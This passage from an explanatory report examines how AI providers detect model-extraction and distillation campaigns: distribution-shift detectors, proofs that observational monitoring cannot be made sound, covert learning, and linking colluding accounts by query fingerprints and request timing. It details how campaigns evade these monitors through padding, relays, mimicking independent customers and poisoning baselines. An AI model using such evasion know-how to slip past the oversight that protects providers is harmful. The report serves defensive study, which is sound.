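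$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{mixed}}=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{pure}}$$

At an attacker share of 10%, the squared MMD falls to 1/100 of its value for a pure attack, and at 5% it falls to 1/400. In the medical example, it drops from 0.3 to 0.003 at 10% and 0.00075 at 5%. At a low enough share, it is no larger than the chance differences between legitimate windows.

These chance differences shrink roughly in proportion as the window grows. To detect an attack with half the share of traffic equally well, the provider would therefore need a window about four times as large. Detecting an attack that makes up 1% of the traffic as easily as one that makes up 5% of a 1,500-query window would take a window of about 37,500 queries.

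Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news and real chatbot conversations. Where they could, the researchers chose normal queries from the same kind of task as the attack, so that the detector had to distinguish, for example, medical extraction queries from ordinary medical questions.

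They adapted several older methods to the same embeddings and windows. One, based on the Mahalanobis distance, scores each query by how far it lies from the centre of past traffic, adjusting for how much that traffic varies in each direction. The table shows the percentage of windows each method flagged.

| Method | No attack | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
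| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

MMD detected every window that consisted entirely of attack queries, 93.7% of those with 150 attack queries among 1,500, and 59.0% of those with 75 among 1,500. PRADA missed more than a fifth of the windows that consisted entirely of attack queries. The Mahalanobis method detected more of the windows with 75 attack queries than MMD did, but it also flagged one in seven legitimate windows.

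Suppose a service checks 10,000 windows a day, and attack queries make up 10% of the traffic in ten of them. MMD would flag about nine of those ten windows and 30 legitimate ones. PRADA would flag two or three of the ten and about 730 legitimate ones.

PRADA and SEAT were designed to analyze one account's queries in the order they arrive. The comparison tested them on text embeddings in windows that mix many users' queries, so it does not show how well they work in their intended setting.

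A threshold set at the 95th percentile produces 0.3% false positives rather than the expected 5%, probably because of averaging. The provider sets the threshold from single comparisons between two batches but scores a new window by the average of 20 comparisons, which varies less than a single comparison.

The 0.3% also comes from favourable conditions, because in each combination the legitimate windows came from the same collection as the past queries that set the threshold. Real customers change what they ask about, and the same detector raises false alarms on real traffic from one week to the next. If an extraction was already under way when the provider gathered its past queries, the detector also treats the attack's queries as normal.

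The window size limits what the detector can protect. Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression with 650 queries, too few to fill the first window. The average account in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 would not have filled a window either. To catch such campaigns, the provider has to combine queries from several accounts in one window. A flag then applies to the whole window and does not identify the attacker.

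The attacks based on Wikipedia text were the hardest to detect at low shares, because their queries were close in meaning to the normal ones. If the attacker's queries had the same distribution as the normal ones, $\mu_a$ would equal $\mu_b$ and the MMD would be zero at every share, including 100%, so no window would be large enough to detect the attack. A company that sends Claude its own customers' questions comes close to this case.

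### Whether observation can be proved sufficient

A better statistic might catch attacks that MMD misses. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) examines whether any such method could be proven secure.

Karchmer calls a defence observational if it tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. PRADA, VarDetect and the MMD detector all do this. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches dishonest clients and prevents them from reconstructing the model.

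A defence that is both complete and sound could lead to a proof of security. If it admits only clients whose queries look like a random sample of honest inputs, an attacker has to learn the model from random examples. For some kinds of model, there are good reasons to think that this takes an impractical amount of time. For example, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows that learning decision trees from random examples is hard if learning with errors, a well-studied problem from cryptography, is hard enough.

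The provider would like to prevent an attacker from freely choosing queries, but the attacker may be able to choose queries that still look random.

### A function that is hard to learn by watching

Noisy parity functions show how much the choice of queries can matter. The function has a secret string $s$ of $n$ bits. Given an input $a$, also of $n$ bits, it looks at the positions where $s$ has a 1 and returns 0 if $a$ has an even number of 1s there, and 1 if the number is odd. With the secret 1011 and the input 1101, the relevant bits of the input are 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 0. With a small probability the function returns the wrong answer:

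$$M(a)=\langle a,s\rangle+e \pmod 2$$

where $e$ is usually 0 and sometimes 1.

Without the errors, each answer would be a linear equation in the bits of $s$, and $n$ independent equations would reveal the secret. With errors, this method fails because combining equations also combines their errors. Finding $s$ from random inputs and their noisy answers is the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) problem. Trying every secret takes about $2^n$ steps. According to Ozer and Yun, the fastest known algorithm dates from 2001 and takes about $2^{n/\log n}$ steps. For $n=1{,}000$, that is very roughly $2^{100}$ steps, still far too many to run.

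The problem becomes easy if the attacker can choose the queries. The attacker sends a random input, then the same input with one bit flipped, and repeats this with a few other random inputs. If the two answers usually differ, the secret has a 1 at that position. Doing this for every position reveals the whole secret, and the number of queries grows only slightly faster than $n$. But stateful detectors are designed to detect near-copies, such as inputs that differ in a single bit.

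### Covert learning

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, asked whether a learner can benefit from choosing its queries without revealing that it chose them. Their motivating example was a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to test chemical compounds. The company wants to learn which molecular features matter, but the laboratory sees every compound and result and might sell what it learns to a competitor. As far as Canetti and Karchmer knew, every earlier algorithm that learns from chosen queries allowed an observer to learn the function too.

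A covert learning algorithm has to satisfy two conditions.

- *Completeness*: the learner ends up, with high probability, with a model almost as good as the best one of the kind it is looking for.

- *Privacy*: some efficient program, called a simulator, can produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one. The simulator gets only random examples of the function. It may not send queries of its own, and it does not know what kind of model the learner is looking for.

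Here "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. If the simulator can fake the record from random examples, an observer learns nothing from the real record that random examples would not have shown. The privacy condition is meant to hold even if the observer has other information about the function, which matters for a prediction service because the observer is the provider and already knows the model.

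Canetti and Karchmer met both conditions by disguising the learner's queries with LPN. To an observer without the learner's secret, the disguised queries look like random inputs, but the learner can still use the answers. They proved this for noisy parity functions, assuming that LPN is hard even when errors are rare. Under a stronger assumption about ordinary LPN, they proved it for decision trees whose size is at most a fixed power of $n$. The method for trees is "agnostic", meaning the model under attack need not be a tree. The learner gets roughly the best approximation a tree of this size can provide, which may be poor if the model is not such a tree.

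### Karchmer's theorem

Karchmer used this to show that, if the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence that satisfies a basic form of completeness can be sound for a model that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. The assumption is roughly that solving LPN takes at least $2^{n^c}$ steps for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1.

Completeness requires the defence to admit a client who sends random inputs. If the defence admits this client but stops a covert learner, it is an efficient test that distinguishes the learner's queries from random ones, and someone could use it to break LPN. If LPN is as hard as assumed, no such test exists, so the defence must also admit the covert learner, who then obtains a copy of the model.

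Improving the statistic does not help, because the theorem covers every efficient statistic. The attack does not depend on which defence is running, and the learner does not need to adjust its queries to the answers.

How far this result applies to a real service depends on what the service's honest queries look like. In the original construction for decision trees, the learner's queries look like strings of random bits. A real service need not admit clients who send random bits, and VarDetect rejected random images more easily than anything else. A detector that rejects such clients does not contradict the theorem, because it does not satisfy the completeness condition for them.

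Karchmer narrowed this gap by extending covert learning to a class of product distributions, in which each feature has its own probabilities but is independent of the others. The extension covers a smaller class of models, juntas of a logarithmic number of variables. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its variables, in this case around ten out of 1,000. Real features are seldom independent. For example, a payment with several failed attempts is probably more likely than average to come from a new customer.

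The theorem also concerns what happens as inputs get longer, so it may not apply to short ones. Disguising queries with LPN is useless for a fraud model with 30 yes-or-no features, because a 30-bit secret has only about a billion possible values and a provider could try them all.

The proof does not cover language models either, since nobody would expect a small decision tree to compute one. Theoretical results for more complicated models are mixed. Ozer and Yun note that some neural networks with only a few layers can compute pseudorandom functions, whose answers look random to anyone without the key. No efficient attacker can extract such a network, whatever queries it sends. But the network would make a poor prediction service, because its answers would look random to customers too.

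### Why altered answers are a separate case

An observational defence examines a client's queries and decides whether the client is honest. As long as it judges the client honest, the client receives the model's true answers, which the covert learner relies on. The definition does not cover a service that changes its answers, so Karchmer's theorem does not rule out that such a service could protect the model. Liu likewise groups PRADA, SEAT and the MMD detector separately from methods that modify the responses.

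In Canetti and Karchmer's second model, covert verifiable learning, the party in the middle can change any answer. The learner starts with some random examples that it knows are correct, and it may give up if it detects tampering. Canetti and Karchmer proved, again assuming that LPN is hard, that the learner will almost never accept a bad model. In one version, this holds even if the party in the middle knows the learner's examples in advance.

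This result is less discouraging for a provider than the theorem about observation. The attacker can notice that the answers are false and avoid being misled, but if it gives up, it has no copy of the model. The result does make it doubtful that a provider can secretly feed a careful attacker false answers until the attacker has trained a bad model on them.

### The state of the LPN assumption in 2026

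The theorem is only as good as the assumption behind it, and 2026 was a bad year for assumptions about what computers cannot do. The most famous to fall was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that meet a list of conditions. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic take

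$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps when each condition involves a fixed number of variables.

This does not refute the LPN assumption. One could attack LPN by translating it into a satisfiability problem, but the translation would need at least about one variable per bit of the secret. The exponent above grows more slowly than $n$ but faster than $n^c$ for every $c$ below 1. The attack would therefore still take longer than the $2^{n^c}$ steps that the assumption requires.

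Work on LPN itself has not replaced the 2001 algorithm. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) studies the related task of certifying that no secret satisfies noticeably more than half of a set of random equations. Its new algorithm has the same running time as the older ones.

Anthropic also published four papers on lattice cryptography at the end of November, after two weeks of rumours that an AI model had broken widely used encryption. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that one paper describes new methods for attacking two encryption standards with a quantum computer, but that these pose no immediate threat. The other three support the security of such systems. Lattice problems are closely connected to learning with errors, which is similar to LPN but a different problem.

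LPN has weaker foundations than learning with errors. Cryptographers can show that breaking typical cases of learning with errors would also solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes whether LPN can have a comparable foundation as a central open question. That paper concerns the version with rare errors, which supports covert learning of parity functions, whereas Karchmer's theorem uses the subexponential assumption.

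A fast algorithm for LPN would invalidate this proof that observation is insufficient, but it would not show that any observational defence is secure, because some covert learning does not need LPN. Canetti and Karchmer give a method for learning juntas of a logarithmic number of variables that hides the learner's purpose perfectly, even from an observer with unlimited computing power. The learner needs a supply of correctly labelled random examples that the observer has never seen.

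## Linking the accounts of a distributed campaign

If a campaign uses thousands of accounts, a detector that examines one account at a time has little evidence from each. The provider therefore has to identify which accounts belong together before it can analyze their queries as a whole.

### Payment, network and device data

Providers usually begin with data unrelated to the queries, such as a payment card, internet address or device that two accounts share. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts partly in this way. According to CyberInsider, the joint advisory of September 2026 also recommends that providers look for round-the-clock automated activity.

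Providers can chain these links together. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, the provider can treat all three as one network even though A and C have nothing in common. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts together, thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week. Chaining can also connect innocent users to a campaign. A university may send thousands of students' requests from one internet address, so a single fraudulent account on campus could implicate all of them unless the provider requires a further link.

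A careful attacker can remove most of the links between accounts. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agencies' advisory describes central systems that route a campaign's requests and automatically strip identifying metadata. Even if every account also has its own payment card, the provider can still see the content and timing of the requests.

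### Finding accounts that lean the same way

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested how much a provider could learn from the queries alone. Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations in which a hash replaces each user's IP address, and treated each hashed address as one account.

Khilar inserted a simulated campaign of 50 colluding accounts into each week's traffic. Together the accounts sent about 1,640 queries, or about 33 each, as many as a typical user sent that week, so no account stood out by its volume. In the basic campaign, all the queries were maths problems from a published training set. In the padded campaign, half of each account's queries were ordinary prompts from real users.

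The monitor works as follows.

1. The service turns each query into an embedding and combines each account's embeddings into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that reflects which topics the account keeps returning to.

2. It compares the fingerprint with what the same number of ordinary queries would have produced, judging by the previous four weeks. The difference is like an arrow. Its length shows how unusual the account is, and its direction shows which topics it favours.

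3. It looks for a group of accounts whose arrows point the same way.

4. It scores the group. The score is high if the group's queries concentrate on a broad topic without being near-copies of one another, since honest groups often send near-copies.

5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than a threshold set from past weeks.

If an account sends queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with embeddings $\varphi(x_i)$, each number in its fingerprint has the form

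$$\rho(\omega)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\mathrm{i}\,\omega\cdot\varphi(x_i)}$$

where $\omega$ is a randomly chosen direction and scale. Each query contributes a point on a circle. Similar queries contribute nearby points, which add up to a large total, while the points from unrelated queries largely cancel out. The arrow is then

$$y=V^{-1/2}\,\frac{\rho-n\mu}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\mu$ and $V$ are the mean and covariance of the contribution from one ordinary query.

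Khilar's original version gave longer arrows more weight, which made it vulnerable to padding. For example, a student who asks only about chemistry might have an arrow of length 10, unrelated to anyone else's, while the 50 colluders have arrows of length 2 that all point towards maths. The method ranks patterns by their eigenvalues, and $K$ identical arrows of length $L$ have an eigenvalue of $KL^2$. The colluders' eigenvalue is $50\times 4=200$ and the student's is 100, so the method picks the colluders. If padding halves the length of the colluders' arrows, their eigenvalue falls to 50 and the method picks the student.

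An improved version, which Khilar calls hollowed selection, first removes any shift that all accounts share that week. It then ignores the arrows' lengths and each account's similarity to itself. For two different accounts $a$ and $b$, it uses only the angle between their arrows:

$$R_{ab}=\frac{y_a\cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a\rVert\,\lVert y_b\rVert},\qquad R_{aa}=0$$

The student now gets 0 and the colluders get 49, whether or not the colluders pad their queries. The result is less clear-cut in real traffic, because padding also scatters the arrows' directions.

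### The frozen test on 17 later weeks

Khilar developed the monitor on traffic from April 2023 to April 2024. Its results on those weeks are probably too good, because Khilar chose its settings after seeing them. Khilar therefore froze the program and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The test also included a third version, which scores up to 20 groups a week and keeps the highest score. The table shows the percentage of weeks in which each version raised an alarm.

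| What the group sent | Original version | Hollowed selection | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Maths problems | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| Maths problems, half padding | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Random prompts from real users | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A maths benchmark, from 10 accounts | 87 | 100 | 97 |
| A maths benchmark, from 3 accounts | 88 | 34 | 93 |

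All three versions caught the basic campaign in 86 to 100% of weeks. On the development weeks, methods that examined one account at a time had caught it at most 1% of the time. Only hollowed selection caught the padded campaign. It did so in 50 to 57% of weeks, depending on which queries the campaign drew. The rate was 89% with another embedding model and 96% with larger populations of 260 to 469 accounts.

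An alarm identifies only part of a campaign. In the development weeks, 94 to 100% of the accounts that the original version identified were colluders, but it identified only 12 to 31% of all the colluders. The monitor also needs records free of attack traffic to set its thresholds. When attack traffic had contaminated those records, hollowed selection detected only 32% of basic campaigns instead of 98%, and the other two versions detected 2% or less.

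The biggest limitation of these tests is that the 50 colluders made up between 14 and 50% of the accounts. At a large provider, colluders would usually make up 2.5% or less. Even the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would be 2.4% of a service with a million active accounts. At shares this low, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns while keeping false alarms near the intended rate.

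Even with 10,000 accounts, the true set of colluders scored above the threshold when Khilar scored it directly. But the monitor never scored that set, because it picked groups of honest users that looked more coordinated. A partial list of colluders from payment or network data would help a great deal. Given 30% of the colluders, the method recovered 96 to 100% of them among 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. However, Khilar assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and used thresholds that the provider could not have set in advance.

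### The most coordinated honest group

Khilar's central claim is that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of honest users in the same week. Honest users coordinate too, often without meaning to. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problems the night before a deadline, and a company's programs may send the same template from several accounts.

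To raise a false alarm in no more than 1% of weeks, the monitor needs a threshold score that the most coordinated honest group exceeds in only 1% of weeks. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. The provider can measure it without having seen an attack, but has to keep measuring it because coordination among honest accounts can change. In the development weeks, the strongest shared pattern among honest accounts was 1.14 times as strong as in traffic whose queries Khilar had shuffled between accounts, so it was little stronger than chance would produce. In the later weeks, it was 2.22 times as strong as in shuffled traffic.

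A customer benchmarking a model can easily exceed the barrier. Before buying, a company might send a standard set of maths problems from ten accounts and compare the answers with another model's. As the table shows, hollowed selection flagged such a group every time. Khilar designed the score to detect artificially generated queries, but in the development weeks the original version caught campaigns of human-written maths problems more often (94%) than generated ones (79%). The monitor detects groups of accounts that ask about the same thing when other users rarely do, and both extraction and benchmarking can produce such groups.

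Relays may be invisible to any monitor of this kind. Suppose that in a share $\pi$ of honest weeks, some group of users behaves exactly as the campaign would. If the monitor raises an alarm in a share $q$ of those weeks, it raises false alarms in at least $\pi q$ of all honest weeks. To keep false alarms below $\alpha$, it therefore needs

$$q\leq\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If such groups appear in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks, whatever test it uses. A relay nearly meets the condition because its queries come from ordinary users. But Khilar did not simulate a relay, and some relays may be detectable. For example, an account that carries several people's conversations at once might jump between topics in ways one person would not.

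If the campaign differs even slightly from honest groups, the provider can eventually detect it. The best test needs about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks on average, where $D$ measures how much evidence a typical week provides. With $\alpha=1\%$, a campaign that provides 0.5 units of evidence a week would take about $4.6/0.5 \approx 9$ weeks to detect. This assumes that the campaign continues unchanged and that the weeks are independent.

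### False alarms from ordinary change

Khilar also tested the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, which compares a window of traffic with past traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong had reported false alarms in 0.3% of windows. The rate was 11.6% in Khilar's development weeks, with thresholds meant to allow 1%. At one check a week, that is six false alarms a year instead of the intended one every two years.

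The difference comes largely from the legitimate traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong's legitimate windows came from the same collections used to set the threshold, but in WildChat the number of users and what they asked about changed from week to week. The MMD test compares the traffic as a whole, so it reacts to any such change, whether or not anyone is coordinating. Khilar's original version was more stable, with false alarms in 0.7% of weeks, because its score is a ratio between two measurements of the same group. A change that affects everyone tends to raise or lower both measurements, so it largely cancels out.

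Khilar's implementation of the MMD test caught 58% of basic campaigns, even with thresholds that Khilar adjusted afterwards to give exactly 1% false alarms. The original version by Liu, Guo and Dong caught 80%. The two implementations differed somewhat; for example, Khilar's used one kernel instead of four.

### The square-root law

The hardest campaign to detect sends the same queries as honest users but sends the ones useful to the attacker slightly more often. A mathematical result similar to those for hidden messages puts an upper bound on how much the attacker can gain this way.

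Let $p$ be the share of honest queries that would be useful to the attacker, and let $c$ be the share in the campaign. The evidence that each query provides against the campaign is, on average,

$$d=c\ln\frac{c}{p}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-p}\approx\frac{(c-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The approximation holds when $c$ is close to $p$. To stay hidden over $n$ queries, the attacker has to keep the total evidence $nd$ below $\ln(1/\alpha)$. If $m=n(c-p)$ is the number of useful queries beyond what honest users would have sent, this means

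$$m\leq\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

In WildChat, 1.48% of honest queries were about maths. A campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks sends 19,680 in all. Honest users would include about $0.0148\times 19{,}680\approx 291$ maths questions among that many. With $\alpha=1\%$, the attacker can add

$$\sqrt{2\times 0.0148\times 0.9852\times 19{,}680\times 4.605}\approx 51$$

more, for a total of 342. The allowance grows only with the square root of the number of queries. If the attacker sends four times as many queries, the expected number of maths questions rises to 1,165, but the extra allowance only doubles, to about 103.

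This limit assumes an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch, and real monitors are much weaker. In one campaign in the table, half the queries were about maths, over 30 times the share among honest users' queries. By the formula for $d$, an ideal monitor would need only three or four of the campaign's queries to detect it, but hollowed selection raised an alarm in just 4% of weeks.

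Khilar also estimated how many accounts an attacker could add without arousing suspicion if the monitor can tell what type of user each account appears to be, but not which accounts are the attacker's. Only 0.25% of accounts in WildChat were mainly interested in maths. At that rate, 100,000 accounts would include about 250 such accounts, and an attacker could add about 14 more over twelve weeks before the number of maths accounts became suspicious.

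To measure how much an attacker loses by hiding, Khilar trained a small language model on 3,000 questions and answers from each campaign. The model initially solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. Training on data from the basic campaign raised this by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the padded campaign and 2.2 for the one with real users' prompts. The best campaign that escaped every detector added 4.4 points, 42% of the basic campaign's gain.

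These figures depend on the model that learns from the answers. A more capable model gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions and nothing further from 900, and padding did not reduce its gain. A weekly check also gives the attacker time to collect useful answers. By the time the monitor caught the basic campaign at the end of its first week, the attacker already had enough answers to raise the small model's score by about 8.8 points.

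### When requests start and finish

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, ignored the text and used only the times when each request arrived and when its answer was complete. Campaigns often run a fixed number of workers, programs that each send a request, wait for the whole answer and then send the next. A separate program, the dispatcher, decides which account each request goes through. Anthropic thought DeepSeek's synchronized traffic was load balancing of this sort.

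Accounts that share workers take turns. Let $X_i$ be the number of requests that account $i$ has in progress at a given moment, and let $N$ be the total for a group of accounts. The occupancy ratio compares how much the total varies with how much the individual accounts vary:

$$R=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(N)}{\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(X_i)}$$

If one worker is always busy and switches at random between two accounts, each account is busy half the time and has a variance of 0.25. The total is always 1, so its variance is zero and $R=0$. When two independent customers are each busy half the time, the total can be 0, 1 or 2 and has a variance of 0.5, so $R=0.5/(0.25+0.25)=1$.

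In a more realistic case, eight workers share 40 accounts at random, and each worker is busy 80% of the time. The total has a variance of $8\times0.8\times0.2=1.28$, and the variances of the 40 accounts add up to 6.27, so $R$ is about 0.2. Khilar compares the workers to waiters in a restaurant, who keep moving among forty tables while the number of tables with a waiter hardly changes.

### From a few known accounts to the rest

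Khilar mainly uses timing to find more accounts once an alarm has flagged a few. Such an alarm might come from a shared payment card or from the content of the queries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to make a model reveal its protected reasoning, and queries of this kind could expose some of the accounts.

The service compares every other account with those already known to belong to the campaign. It checks whether the account tends to be busy when the known accounts are idle, whether its requests tend to start just after the answers to their requests end, and whether it is busy at the same time as they are. To choose among these measures, the service leaves out each known account in turn and checks which measure ranks that account highest.

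Khilar reports AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a test on a server with 742 accounts, the service started with 20% of a pool's accounts identified and 20 minutes of data. The AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for three common ways of distributing requests and for a legitimate company's pool. Other methods were harder to trace, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.81. In an earlier run, agents that kept one account for a whole task could not be traced.

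Khilar repeated the test with simulated campaigns hidden in three hours of real traffic from Chutes, a public service for running models. The same four kinds of pool reached 0.94 to 1.00 among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts.

Even with a high AUC, many unrelated accounts can rank near the top of the list. With an AUC of 0.97, an average campaign account ranks below 3% of the unrelated accounts, which is about 20 accounts out of 700 but 3,000 out of 100,000. In one test with an AUC of 0.97, Khilar selected as many top-ranked accounts as there were in the campaign, and 72% of those selected belonged to it.

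Searching without any known accounts was less reliable. In all three hours of real traffic, the search failed to find a simulated campaign that used its accounts in strict rotation. But in one hour it found a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests. If the requests had been assigned at random, the counts would typically have varied by about 14 either way, so a program was almost certainly distributing them equally. Khilar could not see who ran these accounts, and they may be legitimate.

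If every account in a campaign behaves like an independent customer, its timestamps look like an honest customer's, and Khilar proved that no timing test can then tell the two apart. In simulations, hiding this way barely slowed the campaign when quotas were loose, but it reduced the campaign's speed by about 40% when quotas were tight and the attacker could run only a few workers.

### Why a company's accounts look the same

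The legitimate company in Khilar's test had four workers and ten keys, and used the same free routing software as one of the campaigns. The classifier gave the company and that campaign the same label, because timing shows that accounts share infrastructure but not what they use it for.

False alarms from honest pools matter most when the provider has no other evidence. If $c$ campaigns and $b$ honest pools are active at the same time and timing flags them all, only $c/(c+b)$ of the alarms are correct. With ten honest pools for every campaign, that is 9%. Keys under one billing account don't cause this problem, because the provider already knows they belong together, but resellers and teams that share several accounts do. Khilar recommends starting only from an extraction alarm and not punishing anyone based on timing alone.

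A provider can also test a link between two accounts by experiment. For each request from one account, it decides at random, with equal odds, whether to delay the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If requests from the other account tend to start later after delayed answers, the same worker is probably using both accounts. Because the delays are random, the provider can calculate exactly how often chance would produce such a difference. However, the company's accounts reacted in the same way as the campaigns' accounts, and attackers can easily disrupt the signal.

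In the query study, Khilar proposed slowing down a suspected group of accounts at random times to see whether other accounts take over its work. The test flagged a legitimate team with backup accounts in 82 to 98% of simulations.

### Stored queries and promises to delete them

Linking accounts by their queries requires a long record. Khilar's monitor needs the current week, a four-week reference, and at least eight earlier weeks to set the threshold, each with its own four-week reference, for a total of about 13 weeks of embeddings from every customer. A provider that has promised to delete queries after 30 days, or never to store a certain customer's queries, must either break that promise or exclude those customers from monitoring, which would give attackers an obvious way to avoid detection.

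The monitor could probably work with less stored data. A fingerprint is a sum, so the service could update it after each query and then discard the query and its embedding. For past weeks, it would need to keep only averages, covariances and final scores. But a fingerprint is still a record of what a customer asks about, and a strict promise about data retention might rule that out too. Someone also has to review each alarm, and without the queries, the reviewer has little chance of telling an extraction campaign from a benchmark.

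Linking accounts by timing requires much less data. The service needs only an account identifier and two timestamps per request, and an hour or less of records may be enough to extend an alarm. A provider can therefore use this method for customers whose text it has promised not to keep, unless the promise also covers these records.

### Sharing between providers and cloud platforms

When a campaign uses several providers, each provider sees only part of it. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies spread their operations over several providers and platforms for this reason.

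Companies already share some of what they know about such campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was giving technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, but did not specify what they were. In its September report, it said it had also shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Public reports can help too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how OpenAI used Anthropic's published account of an influence operation to link that operation to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

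Companies can share indicators such as internet addresses fairly easily because each can check a list against its own records, but timing analysis across companies would require them to combine their logs. Suppose half of the 40 accounts in the earlier example are with the developer and half with a cloud platform. The developer then sees each worker only 40% of the time. The total for its 20 accounts has a variance of $8\times0.4\times0.6=1.92$, and the individual variances add up to 3.14, so $R$ rises from 0.2 to 0.61. The accounts look much more independent, although the attacker's software has not changed. To restore the original signal, the platform would have to tell the developer when each customer's requests began and ended, which many customers would consider confidential.

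Aggregators could help without sharing complete logs. Fahey proposed user identifiers to keep caches separate, and these would also let a provider group a gateway's queries by user. This would work for a gateway that operates openly, such as OpenRouter, but not for a relay that makes money by hiding its customers.

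## What the service does once it suspects a request or account

When a detector or analyst flags a request or account, the provider has to decide how to respond. If attacks are rare, most flags at a large service are wrong, so the provider has to consider how each response would affect honest customers as well as attackers.

| Response | What an attacker learns | What a wrongly suspected customer loses |
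|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | That this input or wording sets off the detector | One answer, and sometimes the price of the query |
| Slow the account down | That the account is under suspicion, but not which query caused it | Time |
| Close the account | That something gave the account away | The whole service |
| Return less information | Little, if every customer gets the same reduced answer | Detail the customer may need |
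| Alter the answer | Nothing, unless the attacker checks the answers | Correct answers, without knowing it |

### Refusals, delays and bans

An immediate refusal helps an attacker learn what the detector reacts to, because the attacker can change one thing and try again until a request gets through. A later ban reveals less because the attacker can't tell which of many earlier queries led to it, but the attacker keeps the answers to those queries.

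Banning accounts quickly can still make a campaign much more expensive. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts averaged about 860 exchanges a day each. If Anthropic had closed every account two hours after it started, each would have made about 72 exchanges, and Alibaba would have needed about 42,000 new accounts a day to keep the same pace. Attackers do replace banned accounts quickly, and Just Security notes that they did so within hours in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026.

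A ban also does the most harm when the suspicion is wrong. If a company's product runs on the model, the product stops working until someone at the provider reviews the case. Slowing an account down with lower limits, delays or computing puzzles is milder and easier to reverse. But a five-second delay per request adds 25 minutes to a job in which an AI agent sends 300 requests one after another.

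### Returning less information

A provider can round the confidence scores its classifier returns. In the four-payment attack on a small fraud classifier, the outsider received scores with four decimal places. With two decimal places, the scores would be 0.05, 0.27, 0.02 and 0.08, and the outsider would calculate a constant of −2.94 and weights of 1.95, −0.95 and 0.50, compared with true values of −3, 2, −1 and 0.5. For a new customer with different countries and four failed attempts, the copy and the original would both give a confidence of 0.73.

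If the service reported only whether the confidence was above 50%, all four payments would get the same answer and the outsider would learn very little from them. But an honest shop could no longer pick out borderline payments for manual review.

Attackers of language models are most interested in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and gives customers a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports Anthropic's experiment on how much this helps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a model distilled from Claude Opus 4.8 using its full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one distilled using summaries scored 71.8%.

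How much this gap matters depends on the score of the student (the model being trained) before training, which the article does not give. If it started at 70%, summaries prevented about four fifths of the improvement, but if it started at 40%, only about a fifth. Either way, a model that scores 71.8% is still useful to a competitor.

Honest customers also lose access to the reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) reports finding a 600-character signature where he expected the reasoning in the logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer. Customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning. McCanna warns developers not to promise anyone an audit trail, because a summary of the reasoning is not a record of what led the agent to act.

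### OpenAI's July campaign

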